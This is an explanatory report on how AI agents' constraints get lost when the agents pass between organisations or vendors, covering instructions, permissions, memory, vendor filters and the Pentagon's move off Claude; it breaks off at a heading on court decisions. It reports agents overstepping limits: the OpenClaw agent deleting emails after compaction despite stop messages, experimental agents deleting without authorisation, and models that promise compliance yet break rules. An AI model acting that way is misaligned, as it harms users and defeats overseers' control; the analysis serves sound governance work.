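# Transferring a deployed AI agent between organisations without losing its constraints

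## What an AI agent is made of and how it changes hands

An AI agent is a language model with instructions, tools and often a memory, which together let it carry out tasks in other systems, such as answering a customer's email, updating a database or paying a refund. Companies use agents to write code, serve customers and handle office work, and outsourcing suppliers now build them into the services they sell, as the law firm Allens describes in *AI agents redefining outsourcing* (2025). An agent can therefore change hands while it is in use, for example when a company buys a competitor that runs one, a retailer replaces the supplier whose agent answers its customers, or a software vendor withdraws the product an agent runs on. The transferring organisation is the one that ran or supplied the agent before the change. The receiving organisation is the one that runs it, or is responsible for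 it, afterwards.

A constraint is anything that limits what an agent does, whether someone wrote it down, built it into software, trained it into the model or agreed it in a contract. Constraints sit in different parts of the agent, and different organisations own those parts, so a transfer can carry some across and drop others. Losing a constraint triggers no error message, because the software runs without it. There is no settled method for preventing such losses. Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said in IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, "We're just not even sure what we need to migrate."

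### The parts of a deployed agent

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) explains that a model becomes an agent only when other software, called the harness, gives it tools, carries information from one call to the next and runs it in a loop.

Suppose a customer asks for a refund. The harness assembles the model's input from the standing instructions, anything relevant from earlier sessions, and the customer's message. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to do something such as look up an order. The harness checks the call against its rules, carries it out, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches its limit on rounds.

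Seven parts matter in a transfer:

- The model, which most organisations reach through a vendor's online service.
- The harness.
- The instructions, a standing text (often called the system prompt) that sets out the agent's role and rules.
- The connectors, which are links that let the agent act in another system such as email or a customer database, together with the credentials: the keys, tokens or accounts that prove to that system that the agent may act there.
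- The memory store, meaning whatever the agent has saved outside the model and can read again in later sessions.
- The safety configuration, which covers the filters, approval steps, spending limits, monitoring and alerts around the agent.
- The people who approve its actions, read its alerts and remember why the odder rules exist.

Published lists of an agent's parts differ. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three: model, tools and instructions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, lists eight, including controls and logging. The word "harness" also has more than one meaning. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses it for the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under, and treats tools as a separate part. Gertler and colleagues use it for the whole software layer between the model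 and the outside world, including tools, memory and permissions. In a contract that promises delivery of "the harness", the term could therefore mean a few pages of text or an entire software system.

The difference matters because the same model can behave differently in another harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a test on 50 mobile-app programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though the comparison did not control for computing effort. They also report preliminary OpenAI experiments in which a model's measured tendency to break into systems outside its task could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt, compared with a research set-up. That figure comes from the developer's own test and covers one kind of behaviour. Still, an organisation that receives an agent and replaces its harness should not assume that it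 has the same agent, even if it keeps the model.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines an agent by its recorded identity, its memory, and its "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, harness, server and chat channels can all be replaced without making it a different agent. Zhao and Zhao moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, changing the model and harness at once, and its identity, memory and task records survived. They do not claim that it behaved the same afterwards. This definition is awkward for constraints, because an agent could lose any limit that came from the old model's training and still count as the same agent.

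### Where constraints sit

A constraint can sit in six places: the instructions, the permissions, the memory store, the model's training, the vendor's platform, and a contract or human procedure. These differ in how firmly the constraint holds and who can change it.

Instructions are the easiest kind of constraint to use, since anyone can add a sentence, but among the weakest, because the model reads the sentence but nothing enforces it. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building constraints into an agent's execution, argues that prompts cannot enforce hard limits because the model may ignore a rule, reinterpret it or get round it through a tool. The paper is promoting its own alternative, and it accepts prompts for tone and style. IMDA takes a milder view that seems closer to practice. It recommends fixed rules for higher-risk actions but accepts that some harms are hard to define that way.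 For example, no database setting can recognise legal advice, so a ban on it has to depend on a model's judgement somewhere.

Permissions are rules, enforced by software, that determine which systems the agent can open, whether it can change records or only read them, and which actions need a person's approval. The same limit can often be set as either an instruction or a permission. In an example from Anthropic, a harness includes an instruction for its model, Claude, to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. If the expense system itself blocks such claims until a person approves them, the limit holds whatever the model writes. IMDA recommends this second arrangement for tools that an agent should not use freely.

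A sandbox limits what the agent can technically reach, while permission rules determine what it may do within that boundary without asking. Gertler and colleagues point out that either can fail while the other works. For example, a working sandbox does not stop an agent from deleting every file inside it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) also describes many harnesses that layer their settings by user, project and organisation. If only the project's settings are copied in a transfer, the copy will probably leave out the rules that the old organisation applied to everything it ran.

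People are most likely to overlook the constraints in an agent's memory store. For example, if a supervisor tells the agent to leave a certain customer's account alone and the agent saves a note, that note now works as a constraint. Nobody designed it as one, and it may not appear in any policy document.

Training puts constraints in the model itself. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and Anthropic also trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations instead of making assumptions. The organisations on either side of a transfer usually cannot inspect these constraints, and cannot copy them into another model.

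Vendors add their own filters, which check the text going into and out of the model for abuse. *SARC* points out that a filter on the model's output cannot catch a violation that happens as an effect on the world. For example, an agent can issue a wrongful refund without writing any forbidden words.

Finally, a constraint may exist only as a contract clause or as something people do. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) separates a guardrail, which a program applies, from an oversight policy, which says where a human must step in. The policy depends on careful review, but reviewers tire of alerts and approve without looking. IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change the agent's actions, since a very low rate may mean they have stopped reading. A receiving organisation that copies the approval screen still needs reviewers who know which actions to refuse.

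### The kinds of transfer

When a buyer purchases a company's shares, the company remains the same legal person. Its agent, vendor accounts, staff and liabilities normally stay where they are. Katten's *AI Deals Call for Tailored Approach to Address Hidden Risks* warns that a buyer who inherits a model trained on contested data may also inherit significant hidden liability. The agent's constraints are fairly safe at this stage, but they are at risk later, when the buyer merges the two companies' systems and moves the agent onto the buyer's accounts.

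In an asset purchase, the buyer takes only what the agreement lists. Obhan and Chimni (2026), in *The company is not the capability*, use the AI coding company Windsurf to show how widely a business's parts can be dispersed. In July 2025, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and leading researchers and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology, for a reported $2.4 billion. Days later, Cognition AI bought Windsurf's intellectual property, product, brand and business, and took on most of the remaining teams. Windsurf was a company that made agents, not a single deployed agent, but a deployed agent's parts can be separated in the same way. One party may own the code, another may license the model, and the employees who know the reasons for the settings may have left.

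A division often relies on its parent company's vendor contracts, log-in system and central filters. When the parent sells the division, the buyer gets the division's agent without the group-wide controls that surrounded it. Deloitte notes that buyers in AI deals may hold back a significant part of the price until the seller shows that the transfer is complete, which gives the seller a reason to look for anything missing.

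How an agent is transferred in an outsourcing deal depends on who built it and where it runs. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) describes three routes. A company can buy the tools and configure its own agents, hand a whole business process to a supplier that uses agents internally, or hire an integrator to build agents inside the company's own systems, typically with the company holding the contracts for the AI tools. A company on the second route owns the fewest parts, so it has the most to recover when it leaves. SCL's *Outsourcing Contracts and AI* (2026), by a team from the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, notes that the outgoing supplier may refuse to license its AI to its replacement or explain how it works, because the replacement is likely to be a competitor. Employees sometimes move with the work under the UK's TUPE rules,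 and they may be the best surviving source on how the agent was run.

A company can also bring the work in-house, which gives it control but also makes it bear the risk of errors. Lawyers Weekly's *Agentic AI and the future of outsourcing* points out that under outsourcing the supplier is contractually liable for errors in the service, whereas a company running its own AI is itself responsible for the outputs.

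Vendor exit is the end of a supplier's service through termination, withdrawal of the product, a legal order or insolvency. The customer may have little time to move, and the vendor may have little interest in helping. Customers can discover too late that the provider holds most of the knowledge they need for the move, according to Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* (2026). The difficulty of the move also depends on a design choice made years earlier. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, argues that an institution can change models without re-engineering only if its harness has a genuine vendor-neutral layer between itself and the model service.

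What usually happens to each part in a transfer depends on who holds the account, the code or the file. Contracts can change almost any of these outcomes.

| Kind of transfer | Model | Harness | Instructions | Connectors and credentials | Memory store | Safety configuration | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of shares | Stays | Stays | Stay | Stay | Stays | Stays | Stay |
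| Purchase of assets | New vendor contract | Moves if listed | Move if listed | Rebuild | Moves if listed | Rebuild | Some move |
| Sale of a division | New vendor contract | Copy or rebuild | Move, without group-wide rules | Rebuild | Moves once separated from the parent's data | Rebuild | Most move |
| Start or change of outsourcing supplier | New supplier's choice | Rebuild | Move if handed over | Rebuild | Moves if handed over | Rebuild | Mostly new |
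| Bringing work in-house | New vendor contract | Rebuild | Move if handed over | Rebuild | Moves if handed over | Rebuild | Mostly new |
| Vendor exit | Replace if the vendor supplied it | Rebuild if the vendor supplied it | Move if exported in time | Rebuild | Moves if exported in time | Rebuild | Stay |

Outside a share purchase, an agent's instructions and saved notes, which are text, transfer most easily. The credentials and safety configuration that enforce its limits nearly always need rebuilding, so an agent can arrive with all its rules written down but very few of them in force.

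### An invented example: the refund agent

In this invented case, a British retailer pays an outsourcing supplier to handle customer complaints. The supplier uses an AI agent that reads messages, looks up orders and pays refunds. The retailer then moves the work to a new supplier. The outgoing supplier is the transferring organisation. The incoming supplier will run the agent and the retailer will answer to customers for it, so both are on the receiving side. The incoming supplier buys its model from a different vendor, so the model changes at the same time.

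The agent has six constraints.

| Constraint | Where it sits | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Give no legal advice | Instructions | The outgoing supplier, which wrote the text at the retailer's request |
| Pay no refund above £200 without human approval | Payment tool, plus the people who approve | The outgoing supplier built the tool and employs the approvers; the retailer set the amount |
| Have no access to card numbers | Permissions on the retailer's customer database | The retailer |
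| Leave one disputed account alone | Memory store | The outgoing supplier holds the note; the contract does not settle who owns it |
| Refuse to help with fraud | Model training | The developer of the old model |
| Filter abusive requests | Vendor platform | The old model's vendor, with settings in the outgoing supplier's account |

The £200 limit is an ordinary kind of rule. OpenAI lists large refunds among the actions that should go to a human until the agent has proved reliable. The outgoing supplier put the check in its own payment tool, and the retailer's payment system accepts a refund of any size from any caller with a valid credential. If the incoming supplier connects a new tool without the check, a £900 refund will go through.

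The note about the disputed account came from a phone call. After the customer's lawyer wrote to the retailer, a supervisor at the outgoing supplier told the agent to take no action on the account until the dispute was settled. The agent saved the instruction as a memory. The supervisor has since left, and there is no other record of the instruction.

The retailer fully controls only the block on card numbers, and even that will apply to the incoming supplier's agent only if the retailer gives the agent a new account with the same restrictions.

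## Moving the instructions to a different model

Copying an agent's instructions can take only minutes, but the copy may be incomplete, and a different model may follow the same words differently.

### Finding and exporting the instructions

The system prompt is only one of the texts that direct an agent. The harness also gives the model several others, which are found in different places.

| Kind of instruction | Where it usually sits | How to export it |
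|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The application's code, or the vendor's dashboard | Copy the text, plus any values the harness fills in while running |
| Standing instruction files | Text files that the harness reads when a session starts | Copy the files for the user, the project and the organisation |
| Skill files | Folders of written procedures, which the agent opens when a task calls for them | Copy the folders and any scripts they use |
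| Tool descriptions | The code of each connector | Extract the descriptions even if the new organisation will rebuild the connector |
| Examples of good answers | The system prompt, or a separate collection | Copy the examples and the rule for choosing among them |
| Orders given in conversation | The session history | Export the transcripts and search them |

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like technical documentation. Each one covers what a tool does and when the model should use it, so a developer may well put a rule there, such as "check the delivery date before paying". A new supplier that builds its own payment tool will write its own description, and the rule will disappear.

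One way to check an export is to log the full input that the old harness sends to the model during real tasks, then compare it with the copied files. The log will include any text that came from a group-wide setting nobody remembered. It needs to cover many kinds of task, since an agent may open a particular skill file only once a month.

Instructions given in conversation take the most work to move, because someone has to find each one and judge whether it still applies. For example, a supervisor may have typed "stop offering vouchers" into a session months ago.

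Some rules can move out of the written instructions. *GENESIS* (Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system for mobile-network research that puts its safety checks in hooks, commands that run automatically around every action. The paper describes these hooks as portable across the major agent runtimes. Like a permission, a hook can block a forbidden action whichever model is running.

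### Why the same words can produce different behaviour

*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) divides prompts into the meaning of the task, the required structure of the output, and the conventions of each provider's interface. Across the models tested, the meaning transferred reliably, but the structure and conventions often needed rewriting. Models also differ in how much they depend on the way the system prompt frames their role. The paper rates that dependence as very high for Claude 4 Opus and medium for Nemo.

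Their task was to extract product details from shop listings, such as a laptop's screen size, which has a clear meaning. Limits on behaviour leave more room for interpretation, especially where instructions conflict. For example, "settle the complaint in one reply" conflicts with "ask a colleague if you are unsure" whenever the agent is unsure. If the prompt does not rank them, the model's training largely determines which one it follows, so the new model may answer where the old one would have asked a colleague.

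Different models can also apply the same exception differently. Suppose an agent must not discuss a customer's account with anyone else "unless this is needed to resolve the complaint". One model may apply the exception only when the account holder has agreed, while another may apply it to any relative who sounds worried.

The way people write prompts makes them harder to move to a different model. They try a draft, watch the model fail, add a sentence and try again, so the finished prompt fits one model. It contains corrections for habits the new model may not have, and it lacks rules against things the old model never did. If the old model never offered compensation unasked, nobody will have written a rule against it, and the copied prompt won't tell the new model not to.

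### What studies of model changes have measured

Most research on moving prompts between models measures how often the model gets the right answer, which doesn't show whether it kept to a rule. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a prompt written for one model often performs substantially worse on a second model than a prompt written for the second. They call this "model drifting" and describe it as common and severe. Their remedy finds the best prompts for both models on a few calibration tasks, learns how the two sets differ, and uses those differences to translate new prompts. This improved accuracy.

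Other results are milder. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a test that gave 11 models system prompts tuned to one another's failures, on the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. On average, a borrowed prompt lowered accuracy by 1.4% compared with the receiving model's ordinary prompt. Moving a prompt could help from model A to model B but fail from B to A. In the Amazon study, adapting a standard prompt to Nova Lite raised the model's F1 score from 75.1% to 76.5%, almost exactly what a human expert's version achieved. F1 combines how many details the model found with how many it got right. During the search, the Amazon team rejected any prompt that broke policy, but their results table covers only accuracy and cost.

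Instructions sometimes transfer well. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that instructions tuned on a smaller model, Flash, raised the score of a larger one, Pro, from 72.5% to 80% on a reasoning task. Flash reached 91% with the same instructions, so even here they seem to have suited their original model better.

Examples in a prompt can work well on one model and poorly on another. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Lu and colleagues that the same ordering of examples gave 88.7% accuracy on one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% on another. Those models are very old, and newer ones may well vary less. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) comes closer to measuring compliance, because it scores how faithfully the output kept to the prompt's constraints. The researchers shortened example-based prompts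 for six models and tested each prompt on the other five. Most transferred, but at the setting with the least randomness, the prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on compliance in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They changed the model, kept everything else fixed and measured whether the agent still followed its rules, and they know of no earlier study that did this. They gave three models with downloadable weights the same role description, invented memories of resisting pressure and workplace rules. The 96 test items came from 12 regulated fields. In each item, the agent first stated how it would handle a clash between policy and pressure, then chose an action, then faced a challenge to its choice. Some items added urgency, a manager's demands or an argument that the rule did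 not apply. The study included 5,760 runs, counting repeats and comparison conditions.

After the challenge, Gemma complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Moving the agent from Gemma to GLM would roughly double its violation rate, from 2.9% to 6.2%. Restarting the agent on the same model made no significant difference. The gap between Gemma and DeepSeek is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 5.3 percentage points and the team did not correct for multiple comparisons. The results showed no clear difference between GLM and DeepSeek. Two models with the same violation rate can still break different rules, so a company taking over an agent needs to know which rules the new model breaks.

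All three models promised strong compliance in every run, including those in which they then broke the rule, so asking the new model whether it will follow the old instructions is a nearly useless check. The role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but made no significant difference to the other two models. Kang and colleagues also tried a note telling the agent that its infrastructure had changed but its values had not, which did not measurably help any of the models.

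These differences on multiple-choice questions are modest, but large enough to matter for an agent that handles thousands of cases a week. The study did not cover the leading commercial models, and nobody has published a comparable figure for most pairs of models.

### When the vendor retires the model or the interface

Sometimes the vendor forces the change by retiring a model. OpenAI gave notice on 11 June 2026 that it will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, but previews may get as little as two weeks. The page that sets out this policy lists three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027.

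When a provider shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions that customers have trained on their own examples. Any limits that a customer trained into its version are lost, and retraining may be impossible. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers cannot create new training jobs either. A company that receives an agent into a new OpenAI account may therefore be unable to recreate the agent's fine-tuned model there.

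OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost. To test the constraints, some of those requests need to be ones that could lead the agent to break a rule. The comparison has to happen before the old model is shut down, because that model is usually unavailable afterwards.

Losing an interface can be more disruptive than losing a model. OpenAI's Assistants API let developers store an agent's configuration and conversations on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI shut it down on 26 August 2026, about a year after sending a warning email that a customer reproduced in *Deprecation Notice*. OpenAI wrote that the replacement, the Responses API, had reached "feature parity", but customers still had to move their existing agents. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* pairs each old object with a new one but leaves customers a good deal of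 work.

| Old object | What it held | Replacement | Left to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Model choice, instructions and tool declarations | Prompt | Recreate each one in the dashboard |
| Thread | The messages of a conversation | Conversation | Copy old messages across |
| Run | One execution of the assistant on a thread | Response | Manage the tool loop, retries and trimming of old messages |
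| Run step | A record of one step in a run | Item | Adapt any code that reads these records |

Trimming long conversations is the change that matters most for preserving constraints. In the guide's sample data, automatic truncation is on in the old run and disabled in the new response. The customer's code must now select which messages to drop when a conversation grows too long, and a rule that deletes the oldest first will delete any instructions the user gave at the start.

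Before the shutdown, OpenAI said it would not provide an automated tool for moving threads, and published a sample script instead. The script no longer works because it relied on the interface that has closed. A customer that kept no copy of its messages can no longer retrieve them, or any orders they contained, through that interface.

On 3 June 2026, nearly three months before the Assistants shutdown, OpenAI announced that it would close prompt objects, the replacement for assistants, on 30 November. OpenAI's *Migrate from prompt objects* tells customers to move the text into their own source code, where changes go through review and leave a history. This is better for a transfer because the receiving organisation can get the prompt together with a record of who changed each line, and perhaps why. OpenAI scheduled its evaluations dashboard to close on the same day, so customers who kept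 their tests there had to move those as well.

Customers who reached the Assistants API through Microsoft's Azure cloud had to rewrite their agents for a different service. A question-and-answer page from Microsoft suggests finding forgotten workloads by searching the logs for calls to the old interface. A company that has just acquired another could use the same search to find agents that the seller never listed.

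### Instructions lost when the harness summarises

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called its context window. When a long session approaches the limit, many harnesses use a model to summarise the work so far, then replace the original messages with the summary, a process called compaction. The harness normally supplies the system prompt again afterwards, but an instruction given in conversation is lost unless the summary includes it.

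Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, described such a loss in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her email and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". In posts reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), she explained that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting emails and kept going despite several messages telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer hosting it.

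The details of the story are unsettled. TechBriefly (2026) reported more than 200 deleted emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. The explanation comes from Yue herself. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she also said that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" line she could find from the agent's instruction files and might have missed one.

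An experiment makes her explanation plausible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and the same kind of order. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, when a user told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The order was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30. Repeating the order straight after compaction reduced the number to 13, so an agent may break a rule even when the rule is in its context.

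Estimates of how often summaries lose such orders vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long records of chats, tool use and research, and found that only 17% survived on average. That average includes two crude methods that kept almost nothing, and most of the summarising models were small. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of users' constraints survived. The summaries dropped 6% of requests about what to build, but 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of orders to leave something alone.

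Salle and colleagues also show that an agent's task scores can hold steady while it loses constraints. They ran agents on long programming and research tasks and forced compaction at different points. Scores barely changed for the two models with million-token context windows that compacted often enough to judge. But on a task with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average and the tenth about two, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but it can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation. The team did not find that losing the rules caused cheating, which in their runs began before the first compaction.

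A transfer can change how often summaries drop rules. The new model may have a smaller context window and so need summaries more often, and it usually writes them too. In the same tests, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, against 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. The new harness may also keep less of the original text. *RECAP* (2026) describes a harness that keeps the original task prompt after every summary, which protects the rules in that prompt but not orders given later. An organisation that asks the old agent to write a handover summary for its replacement also risks losing rules in that summary.

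Wang and colleagues' remedy is to have a small model read each user message, copy any constraint into a separate list and attach the list after every summary. More than 90% of constraints survived, and agents then complied on 93% to 96% of test questions. A receiving organisation could run the same process over old transcripts to find orders recorded nowhere else, though a person would still need to remove any that had expired.

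### The refund agent: "no legal advice"

In the invented example, the outgoing supplier's prompt reads "Do not give legal advice. You may explain the returns policy." It also contains a sample answer, which the supplier added after the old model quoted consumer law to a customer. The incoming supplier copies the whole prompt to its own model.

A customer writes that a kettle broke after five months and asks whether the retailer legally has to refund it. The old model would explain the returns policy and point to a consumer advice service. The new model might treat legal rights as part of the returns policy and tell the customer that the law entitles them to a refund, or it might interpret the ban on legal advice so broadly that it refuses to explain the policy at all. If the incoming supplier checks only how many complaints the agent resolves, it will notice the refusals but may count the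 legal advice as a success.

The retailer should therefore ask the outgoing supplier for the text of the instructions, the reason behind the rule, and the complaint that led to the sample answer. The incoming supplier can then write a more explicit version that tells the model never to state what the law entitles a customer to, even if the customer insists, and to explain the written policy and give the advice service's address. While the old model is still available, both models should answer the same past questions, including some from customers who argue back, and a person should read the replies.

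The ban is in the system prompt, so it should still be there after the harness summarises a long complaint conversation. But an instruction that a supervisor types partway through, such as "say nothing more about the injury claim", could be lost in the summary, so the incoming supplier needs somewhere outside the conversation to record it.

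## Safety settings that the vendor controls

A customer can copy an agent's instructions because it has the text. The vendor's safeguards run on the vendor's servers or inside the model, so a customer can export every file it owns without transferring any of those safeguards.

### What stays with the vendor

| Safeguard | How it works | After a change of vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Separate software scores the text going into and out of the model, and blocks anything above a threshold | The new vendor's filters apply, at their default settings unless someone changes them |
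| Trained refusals | Training makes the model decline certain requests | The new model has its own refusals |
| Usage policy | The vendor's terms ban certain uses | The new vendor's terms apply, and any exceptions the customer negotiated end |
| Abuse monitoring | The vendor looks for patterns of misuse in an account and may suspend it | Monitoring starts again on a new account with no history |
| Default approval steps | The harness pauses before certain actions unless the customer turns the pause off | The new harness's defaults apply |

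One of these safeguards can hide how well another works. If a filter blocks threatening messages before they reach the model, the customer doesn't know how the model would answer them. If the agent then moves to a vendor with a weaker filter, it starts receiving messages it never had to handle before.

A usage policy works because the customer could lose its account for breaking it, but the policy doesn't itself block any of the agent's actions. Some companies rely on the vendor's policy instead of writing their own. If they move to a vendor that permits a use the old one prohibited, they no longer have a rule against it.

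An agent can lose some of these safeguards even when the vendor stays the same. If a buyer moves the agent from the acquired company's account to its own, settings and approvals attached to the old account may not transfer.

### Three platforms compared

In 2025, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Gemini API each kept a customer's filter settings in a different place. Vendors often change these arrangements, so a receiving organisation needs to check the current ones.

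Azure attached a filter configuration to each deployed model. It covered hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and by default it blocked anything rated medium severity or higher. Customers could make the filters stricter, but needed Microsoft's approval to turn them off. Microsoft also let some customers opt out of staff review of flagged conversations. This opt-out applied to a particular Azure subscription, so a buyer that moved the agent to its own subscription would lose it. Microsoft's reviewers might then read conversations that the seller had promised to keep private.

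Amazon kept the settings in a separate object called a guardrail, which held filter strengths, blocked words, plain-language descriptions of topics to refuse, and rules for masking personal data. A customer could retrieve the whole definition and run a guardrail on text from a model hosted elsewhere, so it was the easiest of the three to keep after a change of model. A customer that left Amazon altogether could take the definitions but not the software that interpreted them.

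With Google, the customer's code sent the filter thresholds with each request, so the thresholds moved with the code. But code that set no threshold got the default for the model it called, and Google made "off" the default for its newer models. A customer could therefore lose a filter by upgrading the model, without changing any safety setting.

| | Azure OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock | Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
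| Can be exported | Thresholds and blocked-word lists | The guardrail's full definition | Thresholds written in the code |
| Must be rebuilt elsewhere | The filter configuration | The guardrail, unless the customer keeps paying Amazon to run it | The settings, in the new vendor's categories |
| Has no equivalent to copy | The filtering software and Microsoft's approvals | The filtering software | The filtering software and the filters that Google never lets customers turn off |

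A "medium" threshold on one platform can mean something different on another, so copying the thresholds across is not enough. A more reliable method is to take messages that the old filter blocked, and some that it only just allowed, and run them through the new filter to compare the results.

Default approval steps also vary between vendors. In 2025, OpenAI's Responses API required approval by default before it sent data to an outside tool server. Bedrock's agent service required user confirmation only for actions where the developer had turned it on. A developer who moved an agent from OpenAI to Bedrock could lose an approval step because it was a default and did not appear in the old code.

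### Tessa: a vendor changes a system already in use

A customer can also lose a constraint without moving anything. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa that taught people about body image. Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft at Washington University had designed it to give only answers that people had written in advance, and the company Cass ran it. Tessa was much simpler than an AI agent, but its fixed script was a strong constraint.

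In May 2023, as NEDA was closing its telephone helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day. This advice is common in dieting programmes but dangerous for people with eating disorders. NEDA took Tessa offline within days.

Cass had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could now compose its own replies. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass made the change without consulting the charity or getting its approval. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said the feature was part of a system upgrade that the contract allowed. Both statements could be true, because a contract can permit upgrades without requiring the vendor to explain what they do. NEDA said it learned of the new behaviour only after the complaints.

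If the receiving organisation tests the agent in March and takes it over in June, the vendor may have changed a filter or updated the model in between. The organisation therefore needs a dated record of the vendor's settings and model version at the time of the test, and a promise from the vendor to announce changes.

### The Defense Department's move from Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, changed vendors because of Anthropic's limits on its model, Claude. The department had used Claude since 2024. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) describes Claude as the first frontier model on classified US government networks, which it reached through Amazon and the defence software company Palantir. The disputed contract was worth up to $200 million, according to *President Trump bans U.S. government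 from using Anthropic* (Michigan Public, 2026).

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but the contract still barred the department from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports from the later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to include "any lawful use" wording in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses".

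Anthropic refused on 26 February. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the department's compromise wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the US government normally applies to foreign adversaries, and made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

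#### How long the move took

Officials described the migration at several points, but never in much detail.

| Date in 2026 | Statement or report |
|---|---|
| 17 March | The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer says it will take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in operations in Iran |
| 20 March | A Marine Corps colonel says the Marines will not use Claude in the Maven Smart System |
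| 8 June | The department is still testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements on classified systems |
| 10 September | Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says "about 90%" has moved, and Maven "months ago" |
| 11 October | Palantir's chief technology officer says Claude has "already been replaced" |

Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) and Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* (2026) are the sources for the March statements. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported the testing in June. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes Michael's 90% figure, which Michael gave eight days after the 180-day deadline. He did not say whether this meant 90% of systems, users or work. He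 expected the move to be finished by the end of September.

Palantir's Maven brings together military intelligence and helps staff identify targets, so it matters when its model changed. Public statements leave that date unclear. Michael said only "months ago", and the Marine colonel was describing a decision that applied to one service. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, a Palantir executive, said the replacement had no operational impact, but Palantir has a commercial interest in that being true. Anyone investigating a targeting error from the summer of 2026 would need a log showing which model was running on the day of the error.

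Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He did not compare what the models refuse to do. The department set out to remove two contract terms, but replacing the model also changed every refusal trained into Claude, including ones the department may have wanted to keep.

#### What the courts decided

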